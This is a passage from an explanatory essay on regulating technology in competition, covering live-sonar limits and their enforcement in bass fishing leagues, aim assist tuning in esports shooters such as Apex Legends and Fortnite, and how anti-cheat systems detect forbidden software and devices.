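| Major League Fishing: Pro Circuit, Toyota Series and Phoenix Bass Fishing League | One unbroken three-hour stretch a day |
| Major League Fishing: college events | No restriction |
| Major League Fishing: high school events | None in the regular season |
| NPFL | None |

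Boyd Duckett, the league's chief executive, told the columnist Balog in *All In Favor* that he wanted to avoid "single-dimensional fishing, no matter what that is". On this view, live sonar is a problem because it crowds out other ways of fishing, and limiting it to a third of the day keeps those methods competitive. Duckett said that both anglers and fans had loved the limit on the Bass Pro Tour.

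The league was also losing entrants at the lower levels. In the Phoenix Bass Fishing League, a circuit for weekend anglers, each boat owner competes alongside a co-angler, who fishes from the back of the boat. Balog, a former national tournament angler, writes that co-anglers "have all but quit" because it is boring to sit behind someone who stares at a screen in the middle of a lake. According to The Bass Cast, the league said the quarrel over sonar was "fracturing" the sport and that more entrants would mean larger prizes. In the same year, the league also reduced entry fees, moved regional finals closer to home and changed the prizes, so if entries recover, it will be hard to tell how much the sonar limit contributed.

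The league lifts the limit at events where it supplies all anglers with similarly equipped boats, on the grounds that this puts them on equal terms. This exemption fits poorly with Duckett's stated concern about everyone fishing in the same way, because similar equipment removes the advantage of a better boat but doesn't make anglers fish differently from each other.

The league lets college anglers, many of whom hope to turn professional, use live sonar freely. High school anglers may use it in practice but not in regular-season competition. When the league introduced this restriction in 2025, it said it wanted to make competition fairer between students and have them learn traditional techniques. The ban does not cover the high school national championship, which the league runs jointly with another body.

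State school associations make their own rules, even for events that Major League Fishing runs for them. In Illinois, the association's bass fishing advisory committee was still discussing technology in October 2026 (Loos, 2026, *Illinois high school officials weighing impact of technology on bass fishing*). Both of the league's reasons are stronger for schools than for professionals, because a student's equipment usually depends on what the family can afford and a school team exists partly to teach.

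The NPFL has banned live sonar in official practice and competition since 2025. Fuller wrote in *The Future of Forward-Facing Sonar in the NPFL* that the league had considered limiting the number of transducers or the hours of use, but thought such "half measures" unlikely to reduce the technology's impact. The ban covers only real-time images, so anglers may still use 360-degree sonar, which sweeps a rotating beam around the boat. Major League Fishing restricts 360-degree sonar along with forward-facing sonar.

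### What anglers, fans and sponsors argue

Fuller enjoys using live sonar on his own fishing trips, but he objects to contests in which anglers "stare at a screen, targeting pixels" and win with a handful of methods and lures. He wrote that competitive fishing "must be more than an expensive video game". Gary Korsgaden, who has written about fishing for decades, made a similar complaint to the Associated Press about leisure fishing. He thinks people now care more about how many fish they catch than about "making decisions on your own".

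Both men value the knowledge an angler needs when there is no picture to look at, some of which live sonar makes unnecessary.

Defenders of live sonar answer that reading the screen is a skill, and that the best sonar users have many others. In Sports Illustrated's *What to Know About the 2026 Bassmaster Elite Season*, Pat Schlapper, who won two Elite events in 2025, said of the younger professionals, "These guys are more than just LiveScope experts." Another Elite angler, Bryant Smith, estimated that he caught 60 per cent of his fish in 2025 without live sonar and planned to prepare for 2026 as usual, according to WB Staff in *Fishermans Warehouse pro Bryant Smith on Fishing the Elites With/Without FFS*.

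Some anglers and fans also think the limits favour older competitors. JT Thompkins, in his third Elite season, pointed out that the 2026 events without sonar were on lakes "that the older guys have a lot of experience on". One fan, quoted in Outdoor Life's *Bassmaster (Partially) Bans Forward-Facing Sonar for the 2026 Season*, predicted that the next generation would "pivot to another series". Thompkins's point is reasonable. A 25-year-old can learn live sonar in a few seasons but can't have thirty years of experience on Lake Guntersville, so a ban gives older anglers more of an advantage. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the contest should test knowledge of a lake, as Fuller clearly thinks it should.

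Cooper Gallant, an Elite professional, uses live sonar because he couldn't otherwise keep up, but he told Fox News that fishing may be more fun without it. Only a rule that applies to everyone would let an angler in his position give it up without falling behind.

Leagues also have to think about viewers. In another column, *One Small Step For Man*, Balog mocked broadcasts of live-sonar events for their "dopey head-down, rear-only camera views" and guessed, without figures, that the shallow-water events of 2025 had drawn far more viewers. The 2026 season, with four events free of sonar, should have let B.A.S.S. check this. B.A.S.S. kept the format, which suggests that it was satisfied with the season as a whole but is little evidence for or against Balog's guess. Fans don't all agree with him. The comments that Outdoor Life collected ranged from "Thank god" to "What an absolute shame".

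The NPFL also used the ban to stand out from larger rivals. Its head, Brouillard, wrote in *Coming Up For Air* that something "distinctly different" would attract anglers, fans and sponsors. Fuller called the ban a business decision "unclouded by conflicting business relationships".

A common suspicion is that sonar companies influence the rules, because they also sponsor tournaments and anglers. The last Elite event of 2026 was named after Lowrance, which makes fish finders. A coin flip had already decided that anglers could use live sonar there, so the sponsorship doesn't show that the company influenced the rule. Still, a league that bans a sponsor's most talked-about product gives that sponsor less reason to pay.

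Tournaments have reasons besides sponsors' money to showcase new equipment. Chase Anderson, the chief executive of B.A.S.S., described its tournaments as "the proving ground for new technology", though he added that no single technology should define the sport. People who fish for pleasure can benefit from what professionals try out. Terry Rehm, a Minnesota angler whose job and children leave him little time on the water, told the Associated Press that live sonar helps him make good use of that time. That is a good reason for him to own live sonar, but a weaker reason to allow it in tournaments, where saving time in finding fish may remove part of the test.

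### Earlier quarrels over tackle

Anglers have tried to ban successful equipment before. According to Zellers, when bass tournaments were becoming popular, many anglers supported banning the soft plastic worm and flasher sonar because they thought both gave too great an advantage. Today the worm is in nearly every tackle box, and the flasher looks primitive. More recently, some anglers called for a ban on the Alabama rig, or umbrella rig, a wire frame that carries several lures at once and looks like a small school of fish. Crappie anglers have similarly argued over "spider rigging", which means fishing with many rods spread around the boat.

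Supporters of live sonar can reasonably ask why fears about it should prove better founded than those about plastic worms. Fuller replies that most improvements to sonar since the 1950s were changes of degree, whereas live sonar is "a change in kind". But he also calls the first sonar units revolutionary, and tournament fishing survived them. His argument is stronger if it rests on technique rather than novelty. He believes that live sonar is reducing the number of techniques that can win, whereas the plastic worm gave anglers another way to fish.

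Tournaments have also long restricted methods that the public may use. B.A.S.S. had rules against trolling (towing a lure behind a moving boat) and "long-lining" before it limited sonar. In 2025 it limited each boat to one electric motor, partly because extra motors made those rules hard to enforce.

### Whether limits change who wins

If some anglers ranked high because of live sonar, they should fall when a league restricts it. Robbins found little sign of this in the 2025 results. Jacob Wheeler won the Bass Pro Tour's season title in 2024, with no limit on sonar hours, and again in 2025 under the one-period rule. Six of the top ten from 2024 finished in the top ten again. The other four places went to Cole Floyd (up from 15th to 4th), Ron Nelson (30th to 7th), Brent Ehrler (18th to 9th) and the runner-up, who was new to the tour. Robbins attributed these changes to normal variation, which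 is plausible, although he gives no figures for how many anglers usually stay in the top ten.

The NPFL's complete ban on live sonar is a tougher test. Patrick Walters, one of the first professionals to win a major event by a wide margin using live sonar, won the league's 2025 season title without it. Kyle Welcher, the 2023 Elite Series champion, came second. Robbins's view is that good anglers will catch fish with or without the technology.

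Robbins had some doubt about the places below them. Twelve of the NPFL's top 13 also fished the Elite Series. They included Hank Cherry, Jason Christie, Greg Hackney and Gerald Swindle, experienced anglers who had all done badly there that year. In the NPFL, they may have benefited from the ban, different lakes or a weaker field. Elite anglers would probably do well in the NPFL under any sonar rule.

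Early in 2026, two leagues held tournaments on Lake Guntersville in Alabama within about two weeks of each other, under different rules. Drew Gill won one of them, the Bass Pro Tour's opening event, in late January. In *Angler holds on to win Lake Guntersville tourney*, Labbe (2026) credits Gill's mastery of forward-facing sonar, although the rules allowed it for only one period a day. Gill said that on one day he couldn't get a bite without it "to save my life". At least for Gill, using sonar for a third of the day was enough to win, which supports Fuller's view of half measures.

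The Elite Series came to Guntersville in February for what GearJunkie describes as its first event without live sonar. B.A.S.S.'s *Cherry Wins Elite Tournament at Guntersville* (2026) reports that Cherry won on his 52nd birthday with a small curly-tailed grub, a lure he had used as a boy. This looks like the result that opponents of sonar had hoped for. The rule alone can't explain the contrast between the two events, because they also had different competitors and formats.

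Other Elite results that season do not follow the same pattern:

- At Lake Martin, with live sonar, the winner was a rookie, Fisher Anaya, whom GearJunkie presents as the latest of many young anglers to dominate the sport.
- On the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, without it, John Garrett finished fourth and led the season's points race, as Bassmaster's *Elite Analysis* reports. Robbins groups him with the sonar specialists.
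- At the Santee Cooper Lakes, also without it, Chris Johnston won easily. Bassmaster's *Big bass of Santee Cooper Lakes* notes that he had won the previous two season titles, both of them in years when every event allowed live sonar.
- On the Pasquotank River, with it, the winner was Christie, one of the veterans who had struggled in 2025. B.A.S.S.'s *One dock, one new trick carry Christie to Bassmaster Elite Series victory* (2026) attributes the win largely to a single dock, hardly the open water where live sonar seems to help most.

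Trey McKinney won the season title at 21, becoming the youngest winner in the award's history, according to B.A.S.S. (2026). Robbins had named him among the young anglers who excel with live sonar, so one of the anglers the rule was expected to hurt won the first season that required fishing without it at some events. This is good evidence that the 2026 rule does not shut out young anglers. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a complete ban, because anglers could still use live sonar at five events, including the last one, where McKinney secured the title by finishing second.

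Winners are also a poor measure of the effect. A rule could move many anglers ten places up or down without changing who comes first. A better test would compare every angler's average finish with and without sonar. The B.A.S.S. results are unusually suitable for this because a coin flip, rather than an organiser's judgement, decides which lake in each pair has the ban. With nine events a year, however, separating a modest effect from luck would take several seasons.

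On present evidence, partial limits on sonar have not displaced the best anglers. The limits may still lead those anglers to win in more than one way, as Hite and Duckett wanted.

### How leagues check compliance

Live sonar is much easier to police than a chess engine. It needs a transducer in the water, a cable and a screen, and an angler using it has to keep looking at the screen. Officials can check the equipment instead of inferring its use from the catch.

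Major League Fishing enforces its sonar limits mainly with a lock box. The angler unplugs the transducers and locks the ends of the cables inside the brightly coloured box. On the Bass Pro Tour, an official rides in each boat and keeps the key. According to Major League Fishing's *Bass Pro Tour — Forward-Facing Sonar FAQ* (2025), anglers must tell the official which period they have chosen for sonar before it starts, and can't add sonar once a period has begun. Broadcast viewers can see who is using sonar, who has used it and who still has it available.

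To prevent workarounds, the rules also bar anglers from turning an ordinary side-imaging transducer to point forwards, or using a motor that sweeps it automatically to image the water ahead. The tournament director can penalise a breach, up to disqualification. Earlier in 2025, boats on every circuit could carry no more than two working forward-facing or 360-degree transducers. Anglers with more had to declare them and lock up the extra ones before launching, according to Major League Fishing's *MLF Introduces Lock Box to Enforce 2025 Forward-Facing Sonar Rules* (2025).

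Even with the lock box, anglers can use what they learned from sonar earlier. On the Bass Pro Tour, they may use live sonar in practice and during a 30-minute ride around the lake before fishing begins each day. They can find a group of bass on the screen, unplug the transducer and return to cast at the same spot. B.A.S.S. and the NPFL avoid this by extending their bans to official practice, but they then have to enforce them there too.

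Lower circuits have no official in the boat. On the Pro Circuit, the lock boxes record how long they have been open, and a security camera on each boat streams live video. The Toyota Series and the Phoenix Bass Fishing League rely on co-anglers, who must sign at the end of the day to confirm that the boat owner followed the rules. Balog at first wondered how anyone could enforce a three-hour limit this way. Duckett replied that co-anglers had always been the league's "strongest governance" and were eager for the boat owner to put the sonar away.

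That incentive may be weaker for co-anglers who bring their own portable live sonar, because they are allowed to use it only during the owner's three hours, or during the last three hours of the day if the owner uses none. Co-anglers also spend the whole day in the owner's boat and may prefer to avoid an argument.

As of late 2026, no league seems to have publicly disqualified an angler for breaking a sonar limit. The scandals of these years were about private tips. B.A.S.S. bars Elite anglers from getting such tips about tournament waters beforehand, and it enforces the rule with polygraph (lie detector) tests. Robbins reports that many anglers failed the tests in 2025 and lost a day's catch or their whole tournament weight.

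A case from Major League Fishing shows that a polygraph can mislead. In October 2025 the league disqualified Aspen Martin, a co-angler, and Matt O'Connell, the boat's owner, after a protest that they had used a phone to get information about fish. O'Connell refused a polygraph and Martin failed one. Martin then handed over the text messages, which showed that O'Connell had asked for information and Martin had not given it, according to Sports Illustrated's *A Turning Point for Tournament Integrity*. Martin passed a second test, and the league reinstated him but fined him $500 for not reporting O'Connell. Duckett said that a polygraph is "never the automatic final word". In a dispute over sonar hours, a boat's camera recording or lock box log would be much better evidence.

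## Aim assist as help built into the game

In shooting games, the developer builds aim assist and can change its strength for everyone with a software update, whereas fishing leagues have to regulate equipment that other companies make and anglers buy. Players argue about how strong aim assist should be, and whether people who have it should compete for money against people who don't.

### Why a thumbstick needs help

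How far a player moves a mouse determines how far the view turns, so a practised player can often reach the target in one motion. A thumbstick instead controls how fast the view turns. The view keeps turning while the stick is tilted, so the player has to let go at the right moment. Regan Mandryk, a computer scientist at the University of Saskatchewan who studies aim assist, says that research since the 1980s has repeatedly found the thumbstick slower and less accurate than the mouse.

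Kostic, Kisic and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Assistance in Video Games*, explain aim assist through Fitts's law, which predicts how long a person takes to move a pointer to a target. In the law's original form, the difficulty of the movement is log₂(2A/W), where A is the distance to the target and W is its width. Each extra unit of difficulty adds the same amount of time. A target 10 degrees away and 1 degree wide has a difficulty of about 4.3, and doubling its width or halving its distance lowers that to 3.3. Aim assist in effect widens the target or shortens the distance, although the target looks the same on the screen.

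### Slowing, following and bending

The simplest form of aim assist, which researchers call "sticky targets", slows the player's aim near an opponent. The same tilt of the stick moves the view less there, so the player is less likely to overshoot and can make finer corrections. *Apex Legends* is a team shooter made by Respawn Entertainment, a studio owned by Electronic Arts (EA). Its slowdown works at any distance once the player looks down the weapon's sights, according to DBLTAP's *Aim Assists' Impact on the Competitive Integrity of Apex Legends*.

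Rotational aim assist turns the player's view to follow a moving target. In the version of *Apex* that DBLTAP describes, it works only while the player is aiming down the sights and moving sideways, but the player doesn't have to touch the right stick, which normally controls the view. The opponent must also be within about the range of shotguns and submachine guns, where tracking by hand is hardest. An opponent running sideways at 3 metres per second crosses the view at about 34 degrees per second from 5 metres away, but at about 3 degrees per second from 50 metres.

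Other forms of aim assist change the shot after the player has fired. "Bullet magnetism", which the *Halo* and *Gears of War* series use, bends a near miss towards the target. An "area cursor" treats the bullet as wider than it looks. Vicencio-Moreira (2016), in *Player Balancing for First-Person Shooter Games*, describes a strong experimental version of bullet magnetism that turned shots passing within roughly one to two metres of an opponent into hits. An allowance of one metre covers an aiming error of up to about 11 degrees at 5 metres, but only about 1 degree at 50 metres. So this help, too, can be strongest at close range, unless the designer makes the allowance grow with distance.

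Some action-adventure games let the player press a button to snap the crosshair onto the nearest target. Kostic and colleagues consider this too obvious and powerful for most competitive shooters, because it automates most of the aiming.

### What following a target saves

Rotational aim assist is the most controversial kind because it has no reaction time. Matthew Kelly, a former competitor who has used both a controller and a mouse, told DBLTAP that experienced players take 100 to 150 milliseconds to respond when an opponent dodges, while the software responds instantly.

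Suppose a player's crosshair is centred on an opponent half a metre wide. The opponent suddenly runs sideways at 3 metres per second, and the player needs 0.15 seconds to react. The table shows what happens if the software immediately matches part of the opponent's movement.

| Share of movement matched | Aiming error after 0.15 seconds | Time before the crosshair leaves the opponent |
|---|---|---|
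| None | 0.45 m | 0.08 s |
| 40% | 0.27 m | 0.14 s |
| 60% | 0.18 m | 0.21 s |

Without aim assist, every shot in the second half of the player's reaction time misses. If aim assist matches 40 per cent of the opponent's movement, the crosshair stays on the opponent almost until the player reacts, and at 60 per cent it never leaves. A mouse player can't remove the whole delay through practice, although a good one may anticipate the dodge. Once both players have reacted, the mouse player can correct the remaining error faster.

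### What laboratory studies found

Much of the published research comes from Mandryk, Carl Gutwin and their colleagues at Saskatchewan, who mainly studied whether aim assistance could make a game more enjoyable for two people of unequal skill. *Target Assistance for Subtly Balancing Competitive Play* (Bateman, Mandryk and colleagues, 2011) reports that area cursors and "target gravity", which pulls the crosshair towards targets, significantly reduced the gap in scores in a simple shooting-gallery game. Weaker players had more fun when the help made them competitive, and they still approved of it for group play after learning about it.

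Aim assistance helped players less in a realistic game. Vicencio-Moreira built a three-dimensional shooter and tested five kinds of assistance on groups of 12, 16 and 15 players. In a shooting gallery, every kind except gravity raised the share of shots that hit. In a full level, with enemies who moved and shot back and friendly figures to avoid, only the button that locked onto a target gave consistent gains, and players noticed it. The type of assistance explained an estimated 68% of the variation in accuracy in the gallery, but 35% in the full level (eta squared of 0.68 and 0.35).

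Slowdown and gravity did badly in the realistic tests, probably because they interfered while players were still aiming. When a player moved their aim past one enemy to shoot another, the software slowed it or pulled it toward the first. Bullet magnetism and area cursors avoided this problem by acting only after the shot. But unlike aim assist in some commercial games, the experimental slowdown did not follow moving targets, so its poor result is weak evidence about the combination in *Apex*.

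Vicencio-Moreira then had ten novices each play against an expert. The player who was behind got more help as the gap in kills grew. Area cursors improved accuracy, but neither kind of help tested made the matches significantly closer, and the effect on the score gap was very small (eta squared = 0.008). Better aim did not stop the novices from getting lost on the map, struggling with the controls or forgetting to collect health packs.

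The last experiment used stronger help and 15 pairs of unequal players. The results for bullet magnetism, alone and in two extended versions, were:

| Help for the player behind | Wins by the weaker player | Average lead changes | Weaker players who called it fair | Stronger players who called it fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 15 | 0.2 | 8 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Bullet magnetism | 2 of 15 | 0.5 | 12 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
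| The same, kept on for 30 seconds after the scores were level | 3 of 15 | 0.6 | 13 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Bullet magnetism, altered damage and a marker showing the opponent | 4 of 14 | 1.2 | 13 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

This time the type of help had a large effect on the score gap (eta squared 0.70), mainly in matches between novices and experts. Both weaker and stronger players enjoyed the last two versions more than unassisted play, though the effect on enjoyment was much smaller (0.12). Players hardly noticed their own help, rating it 2 to 4 on a scale of 0 to 10. Stronger players were most likely to notice their opponent's help in the version with altered damage and a marker. Their views on fairness showed no clear pattern, and 15 people are too few to detect a modest change.

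Later work suggests that developers don't need to hide such help. *Towards Handicapping for Online Competitive Video Games* (Gordon, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten experiments and found that telling players about the help did not reduce their enjoyment. *How Can Assistance and Its Disclosure Promote Fairness in Inclusive Esports?* (Sako, Ikeda and colleagues, 2025) tested aim assistance in matches between four players with upper-limb disabilities and five without. The average score gap fell from 556 points to between 282 and 344. Both groups rated the assisted matches as fairer, and seven of the nine players thought organisers should disclose the help.

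People also worry that players who get help will never learn to aim. Kostic and colleagues describe a study by Gutwin's group in which, once the researchers removed the aim assistance, players who had practised with it improved about as much as those who had practised without it.

These findings support aim assistance more strongly among friends than in professional play. The Saskatchewan experiments gave help to whoever was losing and withdrew it as the scores evened out, whereas *Apex* helps all controller players, including the best in the world. Every test Vicencio-Moreira ran also used a mouse, so the results can't show how much help a thumbstick would need to match one. Nobody in these experiments was playing for a large prize, and Mandryk has warned that views of fairness might be very different in serious competition.

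Her group also found that winners tended to credit their own skill and losers tended to claim that the other player had received help, which is a reason to be careful with players' complaints.

### The dispute in Fortnite

For most of esports history, console players competed against each other with controllers, and PC players competed separately, mostly with mice. Stronger aim assist on consoles therefore didn't put mouse players at a disadvantage. This changed when games introduced cross-play, which puts players on different machines in the same match, and when more people plugged controllers into PCs.

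In May 2020 a little-known 14-year-old who played as sF Roller won a solo *Fortnite* championship and $25,000, and tweeted "thank you aim assist". Many professionals were furious. Kyle Giersdorf, who had won $3 million at the 2019 *Fortnite* World Cup, posted footage in which Roller's aim seemed to snap towards an opponent he could barely see.

Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, weakened aim assist on PC over the following months. It split its next championship series by platform, which separated console players from PC players, but controller and mouse users still competed against each other on PC. Michael Grzesiek, a former *Counter-Strike* professional known as Shroud, said the argument would continue until each input device had its own competitions.

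### How Respawn tuned Apex Legends

*Apex* already had different levels of aim assist on different machines. A player who examined the game's files reported a strength of 0.6 on consoles and 0.4 for controllers on PC, on a scale where 0 was off and 1 was a full aimbot. Dot Esports gives the same values and reports that an update once lowered the console value to the PC level before Respawn restored it. These values may not equal the share of a target's movement that the software matches, which is the measure used in the example above.

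For the 2021–22 season of its professional circuit, the Apex Legends Global Series, Respawn let controller and mouse players compete together but capped console players' aim assist at the PC level. Mac Beckwith, a leading mouse player, didn't object to aim assist for casual players but thought a top controller player didn't need that much. Eric Wrona, one of the best controller players, agreed that controller players had the advantage, because *Apex* depends on winning fights at close and medium range.

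Defenders of aim assist can point out that mouse users are usually more accurate at long range and can turn quickly to land a single precise shot. Mouse users also have better movement techniques, and a fast PC can run the game more smoothly than a console. Controller player Dalton Hester put the best range for aim assist at 10 feet, give or take 5, and squads of mouse players sometimes avoided close fights with controller squads for that reason. Position and teamwork also decide many fights before anyone fires.

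Both sides can be right, because the devices are better at different ranges. A single strength setting might make average results equal, but controller players would still win more of the close fights and mouse players more of the distant ones. A new map or a stronger shotgun would then make the averages unequal again. A setting that made average players equal also might not do the same for professionals.

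Respawn's developers told esports.gg in 2023 that controllers were the reason submachine guns dominated the game. They were considering reducing aim assist, but said the code was too complicated to simply lower the 0.4 value. So they first weakened submachine guns and improved a shotgun, which indirectly helped mouse players.

By then, almost all the new players reaching the top level used controllers, and several established stars had switched from a mouse, including Phillip Dosen (ImperialHal). esports.gg reports this without counts, and adds that the remaining mouse professionals still had good statistics. The switches are fairly strong evidence that professionals believed controllers had an advantage, since changing device means relearning how to aim. They are weaker evidence of how large the advantage was, because players copy successful rivals and it takes less time to reach a decent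 standard with a controller. A better test would compare accuracy and results by device, range and skill.

In 2024 Respawn reduced the strength of aim assist by 25 per cent in cross-play lobbies but left it unchanged in console-only lobbies, according to KitGuru's *Apex Legends is nerfing controller aim assist following fan feedback*. In the earlier example, cutting the share of movement that aim assist matches by a quarter, from 40 to 30 per cent, would reduce the time on target from 0.14 to 0.12 seconds, which is still about 40 per cent longer than with no help. The distinction between lobbies makes sense because players who all use controllers don't need help to compete with a mouse.

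According to *Caustic Gas Will Disable Aim Assist in Apex Legends* (Aziz, 2025), Respawn also disabled aim assist inside the gas released by one of the game's characters on 29 July 2025, as it already had in smoke. Otherwise, aim assist could help a player track someone the gas was supposed to hide.

### The 2026 changes

In spring 2026, *Apex Legends* professionals argued over a setting on some custom controllers that was said to strengthen aim assist at close range. Aziz reports in *Apex Legends Pro Scene Divided Over New Controller Aim Assist “Jitter” Exploit* that the professional player Mande compared it to an automated mouse script, which would quickly get a player banned. ImperialHal tried the setting on three controllers and said it often got in the way and offered a small benefit at most.

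Respawn restricted this kind of manipulation on 10 July without announcing that the change also affected ordinary aim assist. Some players noticed, including one who wrote on EA's forum that the slowdown near the centre of a target seemed weaker and asked whether Respawn had changed anything (*Controller aim assist feels much weaker after the update*).

EA's community manager, EA_Mako (2026), gave the explanation on 17 August in *Anti-Cheat and Aim Assist Update*. The July change had caused minor differences in aim assist, particularly at long range, and controller accuracy had since fallen by about 2 to 4 per cent. EA attributed part of that fall to players who could no longer use the exploits. It had kept quiet at first to avoid giving cheats useful information. It meant to keep the change and advised players to review their aim assist settings.

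EA didn't specify in the post whether the fall is relative or in percentage points. If a player hits with 30 per cent of shots, a relative fall of 3 per cent would lower that to about 29 per cent, while a fall of 3 percentage points would lower it to 27 per cent. EA also gave no figure for mouse players, so outsiders can't tell whether the change narrowed the gap between the two devices.

The average also does not settle the argument between Mande and ImperialHal, because EA did not say how many controller players had used the exploits. Suppose the losses of those who had used them caused half of a 3 per cent relative fall in average accuracy, and that everyone fired equally often and started with similar accuracy. Each of those players would have lost about 15 per cent of their accuracy if they made up a tenth of controller players, but only 3 per cent if they made up half.

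The secrecy hurt honest players, who spent five weeks adjusting to a change they couldn't confirm. A developer can reasonably hide how it detects an exploit, but this one could have told players in July that their aim might feel different.

Respawn's later updates have focused on enforcement. EndeNews' *Apex Legends* (2026) reports that in September Respawn introduced new detection of unauthorised controller hardware and software on all platforms, and Zouhoum's *Apex Legends* (2026) reports improved detection in every game mode from 12 November. Kicevski's *Apex Legends Will Default to Cross-Play for Console Players in US-West* (2026) reports that Respawn also planned a test from 7 October that made cross-play the default for console players on servers in the western United States. If such tests put more console players in lobbies with PC players, more of them will play with the weaker aim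 assist.

### One device or both

Other competitions have avoided much of this tuning. The Call of Duty League made its competition controller-only, even though people can play the game on PC with a mouse. Aim assist then no longer has to make up for a difference between devices, though the developer still has to decide how much of the aiming to leave to the player. Players who have practised for years with a mouse have to learn to use a controller if they want to compete.

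By contrast, *Rainbow Six Siege* deliberately omitted aim assist from multiplayer on every platform. *Valorant* and *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* also had none when the *Fortnite* dispute began. Players did all the aiming themselves in these games, but those using a controller against opponents with a mouse were at a severe disadvantage.

Separate divisions for controller and mouse players would let both groups compete with the device they know. They would also divide the players, audience and prize money, and friends who use different devices could no longer enter team events together. Organisers would need a rule for people who use both, since by 2020 some *Apex* and *Fortnite* professionals were switching between controller and mouse during a match to use the advantages of each.

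## How esports finds forbidden software and devices

*Apex Legends* turns a controller player's view to follow an opponent, but EA bans players who install a program that does the same thing. The two differ more in who supplies the help and who gets it than in what the help does.

### What tournament rules authorise

The Year 4 rules of the Apex Legends Global Series, published by EA, forbid "any cheats, hacks or other third-party 'helper' applications". They do not define how much aiming help is acceptable. Even a weak aimbot is forbidden because it comes from outside the game, while the game's built-in aim assist needs no special permission.

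The rules also limit which input devices players may use. In 2025, a player asked in a forum thread, semiprocon's *Where can I ask questions about algs*, about using a device called the MaxxStick alongside a keyboard. EA's community manager said no and quoted the rule that competitors may use "a keyboard and a mouse or a PlayStation or Xbox controller". Under the Year 4 rules, competitors must tell an official before changing devices between matches, and they can't switch during a match, as some professionals did in 2020.

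Everyone plays on PC at the series' live events, so all controller players there have the same aim assist. An aimbot gives one player help that opponents don't have, at a strength the developer didn't choose. Players don't always know how strong authorised help is. EA changed aim assist in July 2026 and took five weeks to explain the change, but controller players were within the rules throughout. Equal access and a known strength are good reasons for players to accept aim assist, but it is within the rules only because the developer permits it.

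Evo, a fighting game tournament, makes the same distinction for macros, which make one button press trigger several actions. Its rules allow every macro in the game's own controller menu and prohibit macros programmed into the hardware. The two kinds may do the same thing, but every competitor can use the ones in the menu.

Players can also misuse authorised help. A XIM is an adapter that makes a mouse and keyboard look like a controller to the game, so its user gets both a mouse's precision and a controller player's aim assist. In March 2026, EA said it is cheating to use XIMs and similar devices to automate actions, reduce a weapon's recoil or imitate another control scheme for an unfair advantage. A XIM user's aim assist runs on the same code as everyone else's, but EA offers it to make up for the difficulty of aiming with a thumbstick, which the XIM user isn't doing.

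### Software on the player's machine

Anti-cheat software checks a player's machine or the game server for forbidden software, devices or behaviour. On the player's machine, it can search the running programs for known cheats and check whether anything has altered the game or is reading its memory. But an ordinary program can get this information only from the operating system, and a cheat with deeper access can falsify it.

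Several companies install part of their anti-cheat software in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and hardware. Riot Games' Vanguard, which protects *Valorant*, starts when the computer starts, so that it is already running when a player tries to load a cheat.

Even a program in the kernel can miss a cheat it doesn't recognise, or one that runs on separate hardware. In December 2025 Riot reported that some motherboards from four large manufacturers did not switch on a memory protection feature early enough, which cheating devices could exploit. Riot began requiring some players to install the manufacturers' fixes before they could play.

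Publishers' figures on how well anti-cheat software works are hard to interpret. EA said in November 2025 that Javelin, its kernel-level system, had blocked nearly 2.4 million attempts to cheat in *Battlefield 6* since the game's release the month before. One person can make many attempts, so this figure doesn't show how many people tried to cheat. EA also estimated that about 98 per cent of matches had no cheaters. If every match had 64 players and cheaters were spread at random, about one player in 3,200 would be cheating. Many matches are smaller, which would make the share higher. The 98 per cent figure also depends on EA's estimate of how many cheaters it failed to detect.

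FinalBoss' article *Apex Legends is now hunting hardware cheats* cites reports of roughly 2,000 bans in a wave against XIM users on 18 February 2026, but notes that Respawn had published no verified total for the year.

In 2024, Sam Collins, Marius Muench and Tom Chothia of the University of Birmingham studied 80 websites selling cheats in Europe and North America and estimated that between 30,000 and 174,000 people bought from them each month. Cheats tended to cost more for games with stronger defences. Anti-cheat software may therefore deter some people by making cheating expensive and unreliable, even where it doesn't prevent it entirely.

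Finding a cheat on a machine doesn't prove that its owner put it there. In March 2024, during an online regional final of the Apex Legends Global Series, a hacker gave two professionals cheats in the middle of their matches. One could see opponents through walls, and the other, ImperialHal, had an aimbot. Both were streaming live and were visibly surprised. EA postponed the event. An unknown player at home would have had much more trouble proving that someone else was responsible.

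Cheaters can also exploit anti-cheat systems to get honest players banned. In October 2024 Activision, which publishes *Call of Duty*, said it had fixed a flaw in its anti-cheat system that had caused a small number of legitimate players to be banned. A hacker told TechCrunch that thousands had been banned, and that the system had mistaken harmless text in a message for a sign of cheating.

Kernel software poses a greater risk to privacy and security than any other kind of check. A program in the kernel can read almost anything on the computer, including files unrelated to the game, and players must trust the company not to. In 2024, Christoph Dorner and Lukas Daniel Klausner compared four kernel-level systems with rootkits, malicious programs that hide deep in an operating system, and concluded that two of the four behaved like rootkits. A mistake in such software can also harm people who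 have never played the game. In 2022, criminals used the anti-cheat driver from *Genshin Impact* to switch off antivirus programs before installing ransomware.

Some honest players lose access to games because of anti-cheat measures. In late 2024, EA blocked *Apex Legends* on Linux, including on Valve's Steam Deck, a handheld PC, because it considered Linux a common route for cheats.

### What the server can see

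The server receives every player's movements and shots, so it can look for play that no person could produce. *PUBG Broadens Console Anti-Cheat to Target Lag Switches and Single-Fire Tools* (Kicevski, 2026) describes how the makers of the shooter *PUBG* extended their console checks to tools that fire faster than is physically possible. They also targeted lag switches, which players use to disrupt their own connection for an advantage.

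A limit based on what human fingers can do should catch few honest players, but it catches only the crudest tools, so developers also look for patterns over many shots. Suppose an honest player, by guessing where opponents will be, fires within a tenth of a second of an opponent appearing in 2 per cent of encounters. Over 50 encounters, that player has a 64 per cent chance of doing it at least once, so a single such shot is almost no evidence of cheating. The chance of doing it ten times or more is about one in 20 million.

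The 2 per cent figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. A professional who knows the map and hears footsteps may guess right far more often than a beginner. In a game with many millions of players, some honest players will get even very rare scores, as happens in chess.

Aim assist makes cheating harder for the server to detect, because part of a controller player's aim responds instantly when an opponent dodges. A detector that ignored this would flag honest controller players, but one that simply allowed for it would be easier to evade for anyone using a device that makes the game treat a mouse as a controller. FinalBoss says Respawn looks for such devices by combining behavioural signs, such as implausibly consistent aim, with signals from the hardware.

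Kicevski (2026) reports in *Apex Legends Has Deployed Enhanced Controller Cheat Detection on Every Platform* that Respawn tested its new tools for several months before fully deploying them, and that console players get no exemption. These checks are especially important on consoles, where players usually can't install a cheat program but can plug in an adapter.

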